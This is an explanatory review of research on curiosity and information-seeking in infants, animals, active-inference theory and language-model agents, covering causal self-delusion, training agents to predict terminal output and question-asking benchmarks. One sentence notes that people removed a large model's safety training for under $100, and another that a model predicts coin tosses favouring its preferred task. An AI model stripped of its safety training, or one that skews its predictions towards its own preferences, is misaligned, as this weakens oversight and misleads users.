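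Most research on surprise in infants measures only how long they look. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants. On average, infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Different tests for missing negative findings gave conflicting results, so the true effect may be smaller. Pupil size, another proposed sign of surprise, has been less reliable. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 21 infants across four kinds of event and found no clear general effect, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

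### Paying for information that is no use

An infant might later benefit from knowing how toys behave, but monkeys have sought information even when they could not use it to change their reward. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka gave thirsty monkeys a choice before each drink of water. One option led to a symbol that revealed whether the drink would be large or small, and the other to a symbol that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the drink, but the monkeys preferred to know. In 2015 Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Bromberg-Martin found that monkeys would give up some water to learn the result of a gamble early.

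If both sizes of drink are equally likely, the revealing symbol gives the monkey 1 bit of information that it can't use. The monkeys may have valued the information itself. Or perhaps they chose the symbol for the chance of good news, because the pleasure of seeing that a large drink was coming outweighed the disappointment of seeing the other symbol. Both explanations involve placing a value on finding out, which a pretraining loss doesn't do.

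### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, tries to explain perception, action and curiosity with a single quantity called free energy. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, define it as follows:

F = KL[Q(x) ‖ P(x | o)] − ln P(o)

Here o is what the organism observes, x is whatever it can't observe directly, Q is its current belief about x, and P is its model of the world. The first term is the divergence of its belief from the one that its model and the observation support, and the organism can bring this term to zero by changing its belief. The second term is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observation, which has the same form as the loss on a token. The organism can lower this term by acting so that it observes something its model makes more probable.

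The theory treats preferences as fixed predictions that an organism acts to make true. A human body, for example, "expects" its blood to be at about 37°C. If the temperature falls, the expectation doesn't change, and the person puts on a coat.

To choose among actions, an organism has to estimate how each would turn out. The theory scores each action by its expected free energy, G, and favours low scores:

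G(action) = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of ln P(o))

The first part rewards actions that reduce uncertainty. The second rewards actions that lead to preferred observations.

A game in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two parts trade off. A simulated player faces three balls, each red, green or blue, but sees only the ball it is looking at. It has to name the correct colour, which is green if the centre ball is green, the left ball's colour if the centre ball is red, and the right ball's colour if the centre ball is blue. The player's preferences, as values of ln P(o), are 2 for being correct, −6 for being wrong and 0 for no feedback.

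Looking and answering are separate moves. Looking at an unseen ball gains ln 3, or 1.10 in natural-log units, and brings no feedback, so G = −1.10. The best blind guess is green, which is right 5/9 of the time. Its average preference value is 5/9 × 2 − 4/9 × 6 = −1.56, and the feedback gains 0.69, so G = 1.56 − 0.69 = 0.87. Looking has the lower G, so the player looks first. Once it knows the answer, naming the colour has G = −2, which is lower than the G for looking at another ball. The player needs no separate rule for when to stop exploring. As Mirza and colleagues note, an agent that has become certain has no more information to gain, so its preferences then determine what it does.

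In the harder version, the player isn't told the rule and has to pick it out of 81 candidates by looking and guessing. It most often succeeded after about 14 rounds, though some runs took more than 40. Friston and colleagues had given it the list of candidates and a correct model of everything else in the game, and they switched on its preference for right answers only after it had settled on a rule. The simulation therefore shows that a player can find a rule quickly by seeking information, but it doesn't show how an animal would come up with the candidates.

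Tschantz and colleagues show why an agent needs to seek both its goal and information, using a simulated bacterium that learns to swim towards food. When it acted only to reach food, it sometimes learned a poor strategy early on and never saw the evidence that would have corrected it. When it acted only to gain information, it learned an accurate model of everything, including much that was no use for finding food, and needed more data. With both aims, it learned efficiently and avoided getting stuck with a poor strategy.

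Friston and colleagues conclude from the mathematics that "one cannot learn to be curious." They argue that the most informative action depends on the agent's current beliefs, which change as it learns, so no fixed rule from observations to actions could be right for long. This is true of rules that use only the latest observation, but not of rules that use the whole history. For example, "ask about half of the boxes that remain" is a fixed rule that gives the best question every time. A transformer receives the history as its input, so training could in principle produce such rules.

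### The dark room

Animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This is what they should do if they try to avoid surprise, because nothing would happen in the room and their predictions would be perfect. Critics have made this argument against active inference for years.

Defenders reply that the room is surprising to a creature that expects to be fed. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to being fed and 0.01 to starving. Being fed then carries about 0.01 bits of surprise, and starving carries 6.64 bits. Staying in the room makes starvation certain. If a search for food succeeds half the time, its average surprise is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 6.64, or 3.33 bits, so the animal should leave. Expected free energy gives it another reason to leave, because it has nothing left to learn in a room it already knows.

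The reply works only because of the fixed expectations. Jan Kulveit, who studies AI alignment at Charles University in Prague, makes this point in an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Without those expectations, he says, an active inference system would explore a little to learn where its inputs come from and then mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable. Evolution had to supply the expectation of food and warmth. Active inference therefore puts an animal's goals into the model at the start and describes them as predictions, rather than deriving them from prediction alone.

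It is also unsettled how much of the theory is true of brains. Kulveit thinks the claim that brains constantly predict their sensory input is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but the claim that the same machinery produces action is more controversial. Filan objects that beliefs and desires work in opposite directions, and that someone who expects to be holding a cup shouldn't be able to satisfy that expectation by looking at a photograph of a hand with a cup. Kulveit answers that the difference lies mostly at the edge of the nervous system, where muscles can change to match a prediction and eyes can't. He adds that a brain built this way should be prone to wishful thinking, as people are.

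### How pretraining differs

| | Animal | Language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data? | The animal, in part, by moving, looking and touching | The developers, before training |
| Do actions change the next input? | Yes, almost at once | No, the next token is already in the text |
| What counts as success? | Staying alive, which often requires finding things out | A high probability for the actual next token |
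| Is there a body to keep alive? | Yes | No |

An animal that chooses what to observe can focus on what it is uncertain about. A language model in pretraining can't choose its data, so it gets many explanations of things it already predicts well and can't select the page that would help with something it predicts poorly. The quantity of training data makes up for some of this. Developers may also select useful text, but the model has no part in that choice.

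An animal also sees the world from one place at a time. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, compare pretraining to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. If somebody draws a sword and shouts about heretics, the listener has to consider that the scene could come from a history lesson, a fantasy novel or a video game. A person in the room could look around to find out. Kulveit and colleagues think this mixture of contexts explains some hallucinations, in which a model states a falsehood as fact, because fictional worlds are as much a part of its input as the real one.

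A body isn't necessary for information-seeking, since a robot with no feelings could still choose informative experiments. But hunger and cold give an animal preferences that learning more can't remove, and these preferences make it leave the dark room. Kulveit agrees in the interview that a base model has no real equivalent. He suggests that post-training may supply one by fixing the model's expectation of what a helpful assistant would say. Filan doubts that post-training fixes such expectations very firmly, since people have removed a large model's safety training for less than $100. Kulveit replies that human drives are present the whole time a person is learning about the world, whereas post-training comes at the end.

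Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to predict that coin tosses will favour the task it prefers. This fits Kulveit's suggestion, because active inference treats a preference for an outcome as a prediction that it will happen. The resemblance would be complete only if the model also acted to make its prediction true.

### The missing loop

Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models fit active inference quite well, except that the models of 2023 lacked a tight loop from action back to perception. Brains and models both build up a picture of the world by learning to predict their input. Deployed models also affect the world, because people publish what they write, carry out their plans and pick up their ideas, and other software runs on their output. But while a person who moves a hand sees it move immediately, a model's effects on the world reached training only when developers trained a successor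 on newer text, perhaps a year later. Kulveit and colleagues therefore consider the difference between models and living things one of degree, whereas Pezzulo and colleagues hold that understanding has to grow out of action.

They list three ways the loop could close, from loosest to tightest. The next model could train on web pages that the last one wrote. Developers could train a model further on its conversations with users. Or a model could learn continuously from how people respond to it. They expected developers to pursue this because customers want systems that adapt quickly and act independently.

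They forecast that models would become more self-aware and would begin to change the world to match their predictions. To explain the self-awareness, they imagine a person who sees the world only through security cameras in a large building. Knowing their own hair colour would help the person find themselves on the screens, but waving would be quicker. A system that sees the effects of its own actions gets the same kind of evidence about which part of the world it is.

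The slow loop had already had an effect by 2024. Kulveit observes in the interview that many models from other companies called themselves ChatGPT, presumably because so much of the web's text about chatbots was about ChatGPT. These models had learned that AI assistants existed and roughly what they were like, but not which one they were, which they would have learned from seeing their own actions.

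The second forecast needs more than a closed loop, because whether such a loop produces a drive to change the world depends on what the training gives credit for. As with self-fulfilling predictions, ordinary training gives an answer no credit for making later text easier to predict, but a procedure that copies the most successful models can. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* describes a weak selection of this kind, in which a model's explanations spread into its successor's training text.

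### How far the agents of 2026 have closed it

Within a single task, a language model can now act, observe the result and adjust. A programming agent, for example, runs its code, reads the error message a few seconds later and tries something else. Filan points out that even an ordinary chatbot reads its own last token before it writes the next. Kulveit accepts this but compares it to a short-term memory that is never stored, because the model's weights stay the same. He also suspects that a model that learned almost everything by observation can't easily gain a deep understanding of cause and effect at the end of training.

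Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models in programming environments and other simulated tasks, where the results of a model's actions change its weights. This training happens before release, in settings that the developers choose. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so what it learns in one task is lost when the task ends, unless it keeps notes or its developers later train on the record. Of the three routes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, mainstream assistants have made the least use of continuous learning from users.

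A model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game even though its weights are fixed while it plays. Friston and colleagues say that their work was largely inspired by ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to discover by acting. When the test came out, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). A network can therefore learn, before it sees a game, how to discover its rules by trying things. But GPT-6.2 Astra has had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so its scores don't show how much of this ability came from predicting text.

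## Can a system that only observes learn how to act?

There is a standard reason to doubt that predicting text could teach a system to discover anything by acting. Seeing something happen and making it happen provide different evidence. In recordings of people driving, a light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Anyone who sees the light can infer that the car is slowing, but switching the light on by hand would not slow the car. Researchers who study causation call setting a variable by one's own action an intervention, and write do(x) to distinguish it from merely observing x:

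P(slowing | light on) ≈ 1

P(slowing | do(light on)) = how often the car is slowing anyway

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that a program learning to drive from recordings may wrongly learn to brake whenever the brake light is already on, because the light at one moment predicts braking at the next.

### The expert and the two doors

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns to predict recordings that show which door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not how the expert knew. It learns to give each door a probability of 1/2 of being opened and, once a door is open, to give the prize a probability of 1 of being behind it. Both probabilities are exactly right for the expert.

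Now the model has to open a door itself. It picks one at random according to its probabilities, so it finds the prize half the time. But because the prize was behind the opened door in every recording, the model uses its own random choice as proof of where the prize is, and predicts with certainty that the prize is behind whichever door it picked.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse the same game with boxes and call the error a self-delusion. Write θ for the door with the prize and a for the opened door. By Bayes' rule:

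P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ)

The last factor is 1 if the opened door has the prize and 0 otherwise, so the expert's choice reveals θ. But the model chose without knowing θ, and its choice says nothing about where the prize is. For its own actions the factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

More recordings wouldn't help, since the model already predicts them perfectly.

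The error does more damage when the model makes a series of choices. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, of which the best paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, to a third of their previous value (0.25/0.75). But if the model also counts its own choice as though the expert had made it, it multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). The combined effect is to double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

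In two of three simulated runs of 20 rounds, a model with this flaw settled on the wrong machine. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times. A model that learned only from the results of its choices was mostly playing the best machine by the end of each of its three runs.

Language models can make the same mistake with words, because authors know things that their text doesn't explain. A base model that continues a radiologist's report has no scan to look at. If it generates the words "fracture of the left wrist", it will treat the fracture as established in later sentences, because in real reports that phrase reflects what the radiologist saw. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm when the rest of the text makes the hidden facts clear, but to produce absurd conversations when it doesn't. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that keeps repeating its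 claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it.

### A remedy that needs the expert

A formula can be corrected by deleting one factor, but a trained network outputs only the final probabilities, so the factor can't be removed separately. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. The model predicts what the expert would do, then takes its own action, and the world responds to that action. The expert, who still knows θ, then reveals the right action, and the usual loss applies to the model's prediction of it. If the model opens door 1 and finds nothing, the expert's next answer is door 2. A model trained this way learns to try the other door after an empty one. It couldn't learn this from the recordings, because the expert never opens an empty door in them.

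This method, which they call counterfactual teaching, needs an available expert. Once the model opens a different door from the one in the recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Another recording in which the expert opened that door can't show it either, because the prize was behind that door in that case. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and researchers have continued to work on versions of it. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) studies how to imitate experts whose actions depend on things the imitator can't see.

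The delusion arises only if the expert knew something that the recording leaves out. Suppose the people in the recordings don't know where the prize is. They look through the keyhole of door 1 and then open the door with the prize, and the recording includes what they saw. A model trained to predict these recordings will learn to look first too, so it will find the prize every time.

### Learning from recorded experiments

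Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, argued in 2018 that a system fitted to observed data can learn only associations, whatever its objective, and so can't reason about actions or experiments. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested how far this holds when the data include someone else's experiments.

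The experiment used artificial worlds with five variables, A to E. In each episode, which variables influenced which, and how strongly, was set at random. An expert spent five steps setting each variable once and observing the others. It then received a target variable and made the change that would raise that variable most. A network learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens, and never acted during training. But it had a record of the expert's decisions as well as their results, whereas the carried kitten in Held and Hein's carousel experienced only the results of the other kitten's decisions.

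In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could share a cause. The researchers then let the network act in worlds where E depended mainly on D. The network still earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal ones more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had worked best or changing the variable most correlated with the target. The network has separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so it was not built to assume that D would work like the others.

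In another version, a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, and the expert tested only those five. When the cue marked a set of five that the network had never seen in training, the network tested each marked variable once and none of the others.

To succeed, the network had to run its own experiments and train on a variety of causal structures. It did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experimental phase with one in which it only watched the variables vary. The original training data covered 1,277 causal structures. With 428, the network handled new structures less well, and with 195 it handled them badly.

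In a harder environment, the network saw pictures of objects and had to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. It learned much better when it also had to predict explanations, such as that an object had earned the reward for its unique shape. In one test, the rewarded object always stood out in all three properties at once, so the recordings did not show which property mattered. Networks that had learned to predict explanations about shape later tended to choose by shape when each property made a different object stand out.

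The researchers also tried a written version of this game on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four worked games. In each, a player changed one property of an object, chose that object and noted whether it earned a reward. Only two of the three properties mattered in these examples. Chinchilla could still experiment and find the right object in a new game where the third property mattered, if the examples included explanations and reasoning.

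The model had a lot of help. The researchers chose the best of ten candidate prompts for each condition, and the model picked its moves from short lists. It also did best when the player in the examples always tested colour, shape and texture in that order. When the player instead stopped testing after finding the answer, and texture was the property missing from the examples, the model did much worse on texture.

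A system can copy a fixed series of tests without expecting to learn anything from them, so the testing phase alone doesn't meet the working definition of information-seeking behaviour. The choice that follows is more impressive because it depends on results that weren't in the training data or the examples. Pearl's argument still holds for a system that has only observations, but it doesn't rule out learning a method of experimenting from recorded experiments and then applying it.

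### Why text is more than observation

A medical example shows how much it matters whether a text records an experiment. Suppose half of all cases of a disease are severe. A drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Doctors give the drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones.

| | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|
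| Hospital records | 54% | 76% |
| Trial in which a coin decides who gets it | 70% | 60% |

If doctors give a drug mostly to their sickest patients, a model that reads only hospital records, with no note of how ill each patient was, will associate the drug with dying. It can learn that the drug helps by reading the report of a trial, even though it has never treated anybody. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper still come from experiments, even for a reader who didn't run them. The same is true of a programmer's account of changing one setting at a time until an error went away. The web contains many such accounts, often with explanations.

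Text can also hide the reasons for an action. An answer on a programming forum may name the faulty line without showing how its author found it, much like the expert who opens the right door. A model that copies this confident style will name a faulty line even when the error message doesn't contain enough information to identify it. A thread that includes the wrong guesses and failed tests gives a model more to learn from.

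### Predicting the results of one's own commands

Language models now act, so developers can also train them on the results of those actions. In the two-door game, a model that opened doors itself would find the prize only half the time. If it kept giving the prize a probability of 0.99, its average loss on the results would be 3.33 bits. A probability of 1/2 would reduce the loss to 1 bit, so training on these results would correct the delusion. Observing and intervening give the same probabilities in this case because no hidden information affects the model's own choices.

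Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, applied this kind of training to agents that work in a terminal, where a user types commands and reads the computer's replies. Reinforcement learning normally makes the commands from successful attempts more likely. The terminal's replies enter the model's input, but training never asks the model to predict them. When every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from any of them. ECHO adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the replies:

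total loss = reinforcement learning loss on the commands + 0.05 × cross-entropy loss on the replies

The researchers tested the result on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 difficult tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward only | Reward and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, after about 15,000 expert demonstrations | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
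| Qwen3-14B | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

ECHO roughly doubled the success rate of two of the models, but the smaller one went from 12 successes in 445 attempts to 23. The gains on 100 easier tasks, similar to those in training, are firmer evidence. The three models' success rates on these tasks rose from 55% to 64%, 64% to 73% and 60% to 65%.

The models also became better at predicting terminal output. On sessions recorded from a stronger model, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss per token fell from 0.29 to 0.07 on familiar kinds of task and from 0.46 to 0.32 on one set of unfamiliar tasks. Training on reward alone hardly changed these losses.

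Shrivastava and colleagues then switched the reward off and continued training their best small model on prediction alone. At the best point in each run, the success rate had risen by 3.8 percentage points on familiar tasks. On three unfamiliar sets of tasks, it had risen by 10 points on one set, which used Python, risen by 5.2 on another, and fallen by 3.9 on the last. For these three sets, they trained only on sessions in which every command was valid, because otherwise the model might mostly learn to predict its own failures. They suspect that the training helped on the Python tasks because Python's error messages often point to what should change next.

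The weight on the prediction loss had to stay small. At 0.2 instead of 0.05, some runs collapsed into issuing commands that got predictable but useless replies. One possible cause is that both losses change the same parameters, so a heavily weighted prediction loss disrupts the choice of commands. The dark room problem would look similar but is a less likely cause, because the added loss, like the pretraining loss, doesn't reward making the input easier to predict.

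### Does better prediction cause better action?

A model trained on the results of its actions may improve for reasons unrelated to knowing those results. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on wrong results. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Given a situation and an action, the model predicted in writing what would happen, and it received a reward if its prediction closely matched a target. The target was the true result in one version and a result from an unrelated step in another. In a third version, a coin toss decided the reward. No version received a reward for completing tasks during this training.

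| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Match with the true result | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Match with an unrelated result | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin toss | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on unrelated results made the model predict much worse than the original model, but tripled its success rate. The true results added less than three percentage points. The table covers games in which the model could see a list of possible actions. Without the list, the model trained on the true results did worst of the three. It solved 53% of tasks at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 71% for unrelated results and 74% for the coin toss.

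All three trained models wrote more about the objects around them, compared alternatives more often and got stuck in loops less often. The original model was also a poor starting point, since 63% of its steps led to no action when it was given the list, often because the game couldn't carry out the command. Any kind of training reduced this to between 14% and 20%. The feedback still had some effect. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among a model's predictions, success per attempt fell from 37% to 28% with true results and from 35% to 32% with unrelated ones.

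The audit and ECHO both show that training without any reward for completing tasks can make a model better at them. Both also show that a model can get better at acting without getting better at predicting. In ECHO, training on reward alone raised the small model's success rate on the easier tasks from 34% to 55%, while its predictions of terminal output barely changed.

The ECHO paper and the audit conflict over why prediction training works. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute the improvement to what their models learned about terminals. But they compared ECHO with training on reward alone, not with training on the wrong replies, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training itself. The audit doesn't prove that it did, because it rewarded written predictions in a household game, whereas ECHO applies a loss directly to the actual replies from a terminal. Running ECHO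 with replies from unrelated commands would be the obvious way to find out.

Other results from 2026 suggest that prediction helps when the agent has a way to use it. *EnvRL* (2026) added prediction tasks to reinforcement learning and raised a small model's success from 72.8% to 77.4% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 67.0% in a shopping simulation. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method from *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026). The method raised success in ALFWorld from 63.5% to 85.4% but lowered it from 39.3% to 35.6% in ScienceWorld, a harder game of school science experiments.

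Gao and colleagues point out that the length of a result is a poor guide to its importance. Opening a cabinet may produce a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug produces one short line but may decide whether the task succeeds. In their method, a separate network predicts the result of each action the agent is considering, and another estimates the chance of success after that result. Agents trained with these estimates reached success rates of 87.5% in ALFWorld and 52.9% in ScienceWorld.

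Another experiment tested the predictions without changing the agent. At each step in ALFWorld, the agent proposed four actions and a program chose among them. When the program took the most common proposal, the agent succeeded in 56.9% of games. Choosing by predicted results raised this to 61.7% with an untrained predictor and 66.4% with a trained one, and choosing by the actual results raised it to 70.4%. Better predictions led to better actions here because the program used them to choose. Within a single network, nothing guarantees that actions will depend on predictions in this way. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents in a simple grid world could represent the relevant facts and still act badly.

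### What a system has to try for itself

Trials during use give a model facts about its current situation, even if it didn't need trials during training to learn how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues' networks learned how to experiment without running any trials during training, but they failed when they couldn't experiment afterwards. Training text can teach a model which tests usually separate the possible causes of a crash and what each result would mean, but it can't show why a program written after training crashes.

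Trial and error during training helps mainly because recordings of experts, such as the shortest paths through Manhattan, rarely show how to recover from a mistake. The agent's mistakes also change as it learns. When Gao and colleagues stopped updating the predicting network partway through training, its predictions became less accurate, and the agent reached 38.7% in ScienceWorld instead of 47.2%. They ran the frozen version only once.

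Passive prediction can still prepare a model for this stage. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) first trained models on 50,000 terminal sessions that another model had recorded. Models trained to predict both the commands and the terminal's output later gained more from ECHO than models trained to predict only the commands.

Even a model that learns from its own trials needs more than a prediction loss to act well. After enough trials, the model in the two-door game will correctly predict a 1/2 chance of finding the prize behind the door it opens, and training will have nothing left to correct. It will keep opening doors at random, because training on the prediction loss doesn't make it more likely to look through the keyhole first. It could learn to look first from recordings of people who do, or from a reward for finding the prize.

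## Do language models seek information when they need it?

Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Book a table at the usual place for Friday." The assistant has to notice that it doesn't know how many people are coming. It then has to ask about that rather than something it already knows. If the answer is six, it has to book a table for six. A system can fail at any one of these steps while managing the other two, and a test that checks only the booking can't show which step failed.

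Most experiments test whether a model asks for information and uses the answer. They reveal little about whether it notices that it needs information, because they tell it that it is playing a guessing game or that it may ask questions. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models that look things up, divides this noticing into recognising uncertainty, deciding to search, and estimating whether a search is worthwhile. It lists estimating the value of a search in advance among the open problems.

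### Asking and aiming in Battleship

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) turns Battleship into a cooperative game for two players. Four ships of two to five tiles are hidden on an 8×8 board. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a tile or asks a yes-or-no question of the Spotter, who sees the whole board. The Captain tries to sink every ship in as few shots as possible, with a limit of 40 shots and 15 questions.

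The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people, who earned money for hits and lost some for misses. Three language models then played 54 games each as Captain, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. To measure how informative a question was, the researchers turned it into a short program, ran it on many boards that fitted everything the Captain knew, and calculated the expected information gain. They assumed the Spotter answers wrongly one time in ten, so a question that splits the possible boards evenly has an expected gain of 0.53 bits instead of 1.

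| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Questions with nothing to gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.72 |

The targeting score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship tiles found. GPT-5 asked better questions than people and needed about 23 shots per game, compared with 28 for people. The two older models asked far more questions and got less information from each. In one game, Llama-4-Scout asked "Is there a ship in row A?" when the answer could not give it any new information. One person's question, "Is orange vert?", gained 0.52 bits of information, almost the maximum.

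The players also differed in when they asked questions. People and GPT-5 typically asked several early and saved some for later. Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all 15 at the start, before it could use the results of its shots to decide what to ask.

Grand and colleagues then tried to improve the models' play by replacing parts of it with calculation. One program had the model propose up to ten questions and picked the one with the highest expected information gain. A second chose each shot by working out which tile was most likely to hold a ship, given the board and all the answers so far. A third decided whether to ask or shoot. It asked if 95% of the expected chance of a hit after the answer was higher than the current chance. For example, if a question would raise the chance from 50% to 60% on average, the program asked, because 95% of 60% is 57%, which is more than 50%.

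| Targeting score | Model alone | Calculated questions | Calculated shots | Both | Both, plus calculated timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | not tested |

Calculated questions nearly doubled the information Llama-4-Scout gained from each answer, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but its score barely changed because it couldn't use that information to choose good shots. Part of the problem was a poor choice of targets. A program that asks no questions and always fires at the likeliest tile scores 0.61, about as well as people, so most of Llama-4-Scout's rise from 0.37 to 0.69 could have been achieved without any answers. Compared with that program, the answers to Llama-4-Scout's own questions added about 0.07 to the score, and the answers to better questions added about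 0.13.

With all three programs, Llama-4-Scout beat people in 82% of matched games, up from 8%, and beat GPT-5 in 67%. Its 54 games cost $1.44, while GPT-5's cost $144. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the programs. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already do something equivalent in its reasoning.

The Captain is told that it can ask questions and how many remain, and is asked for the most informative one possible. So the game tests a model that has been told to look for information. The choice between asking a question and taking a shot is the closest the game comes to testing whether a model can detect when it needs information.

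### Twenty Questions and forgotten answers

A program can generate possible Battleship boards from the rules, but nobody can list every animal or celebrity a person might think of. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the language model suggest candidates, such as Barack Obama and Elvis Presley. A check removes any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then proposes several questions and estimates how likely each answer would be for each remaining candidate. A program uses these estimates to calculate each question's expected information gain, and asks the question with the highest.

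The calculation also gives low scores to questions whose answers are unpredictable but reveal almost nothing, like the result of a coin toss. In one of the paper's illustrations, "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" gains about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 0.80 for "Is this person European?" In a separate test, models had to learn people's taste in films from five multiple-choice questions. Choosing questions only by how unpredictable their answers were worked no better than asking the model for a question.

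The researchers tested BED-LLM on Twenty Questions with six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 other things, and a language model also answered the questions. Compared with simply asking the model for an informative question, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points and never lowered it.

| How GPT-4o played | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
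|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Twenty yes-or-no questions can in principle distinguish about a million things, so the number of questions wasn't the main obstacle. GPT-4o often misjudged which question would help most, even when it had good ones to choose from. Choudhury and colleagues found that it also regularly proposed candidates that earlier answers had ruled out and became too sure of a few candidates too early. Both problems got worse as the game went on. Without the check, the calculation measured how well a question would divide the wrong list of candidates, and for animals and things the results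 were worse than with no calculation.

These models are all old now. GPT-5 asked near-perfect questions in Battleship, which suggests that reasoning models have closed much of this gap, although Choudhury and colleagues did not test any on Twenty Questions.

### Information worth having

In a guessing game, every bit of information about the hidden answer is useful, but many conversations have no hidden answer to find. A recruiter can learn one bit by asking either whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea, but only the first answer is likely to matter. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, use this example to explain why they studied what models treat as worth finding out.

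Researchers tested 11 open, instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They gave each model a statement and an aim, and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the statement was worth pursuing. The 142 statements came from arguments about 71 controversial topics, and every model judged every statement against every topic. The models agreed only loosely, with most correlations between pairs falling between 0.2 and 0.6.

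De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews about a person's opinions. At each of 100 steps, the program listed seven possible opinions to ask about, normally including four on the current topic, and chose the one the model rated highest. The simulated person confirmed each opinion with probability 0.5. Nobody had told the models whether to cover many topics or explore a few in depth. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, compared with 33 for random choice.

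The same simulation tested whether models avoid asking for what they already know. When the instructions said that repeated information was less valuable, some of the larger models gave it lower ratings. For an opinion very similar to one the person had already confirmed, Qwen2.5-14B's average rating fell from 0.82 without the record of the interview to 0.26 with it. The 7-billion-weight version's rating did not fall. When the instructions didn't mention repetition, the 14-billion-weight model's rating barely fell, from 0.90 to 0.89.

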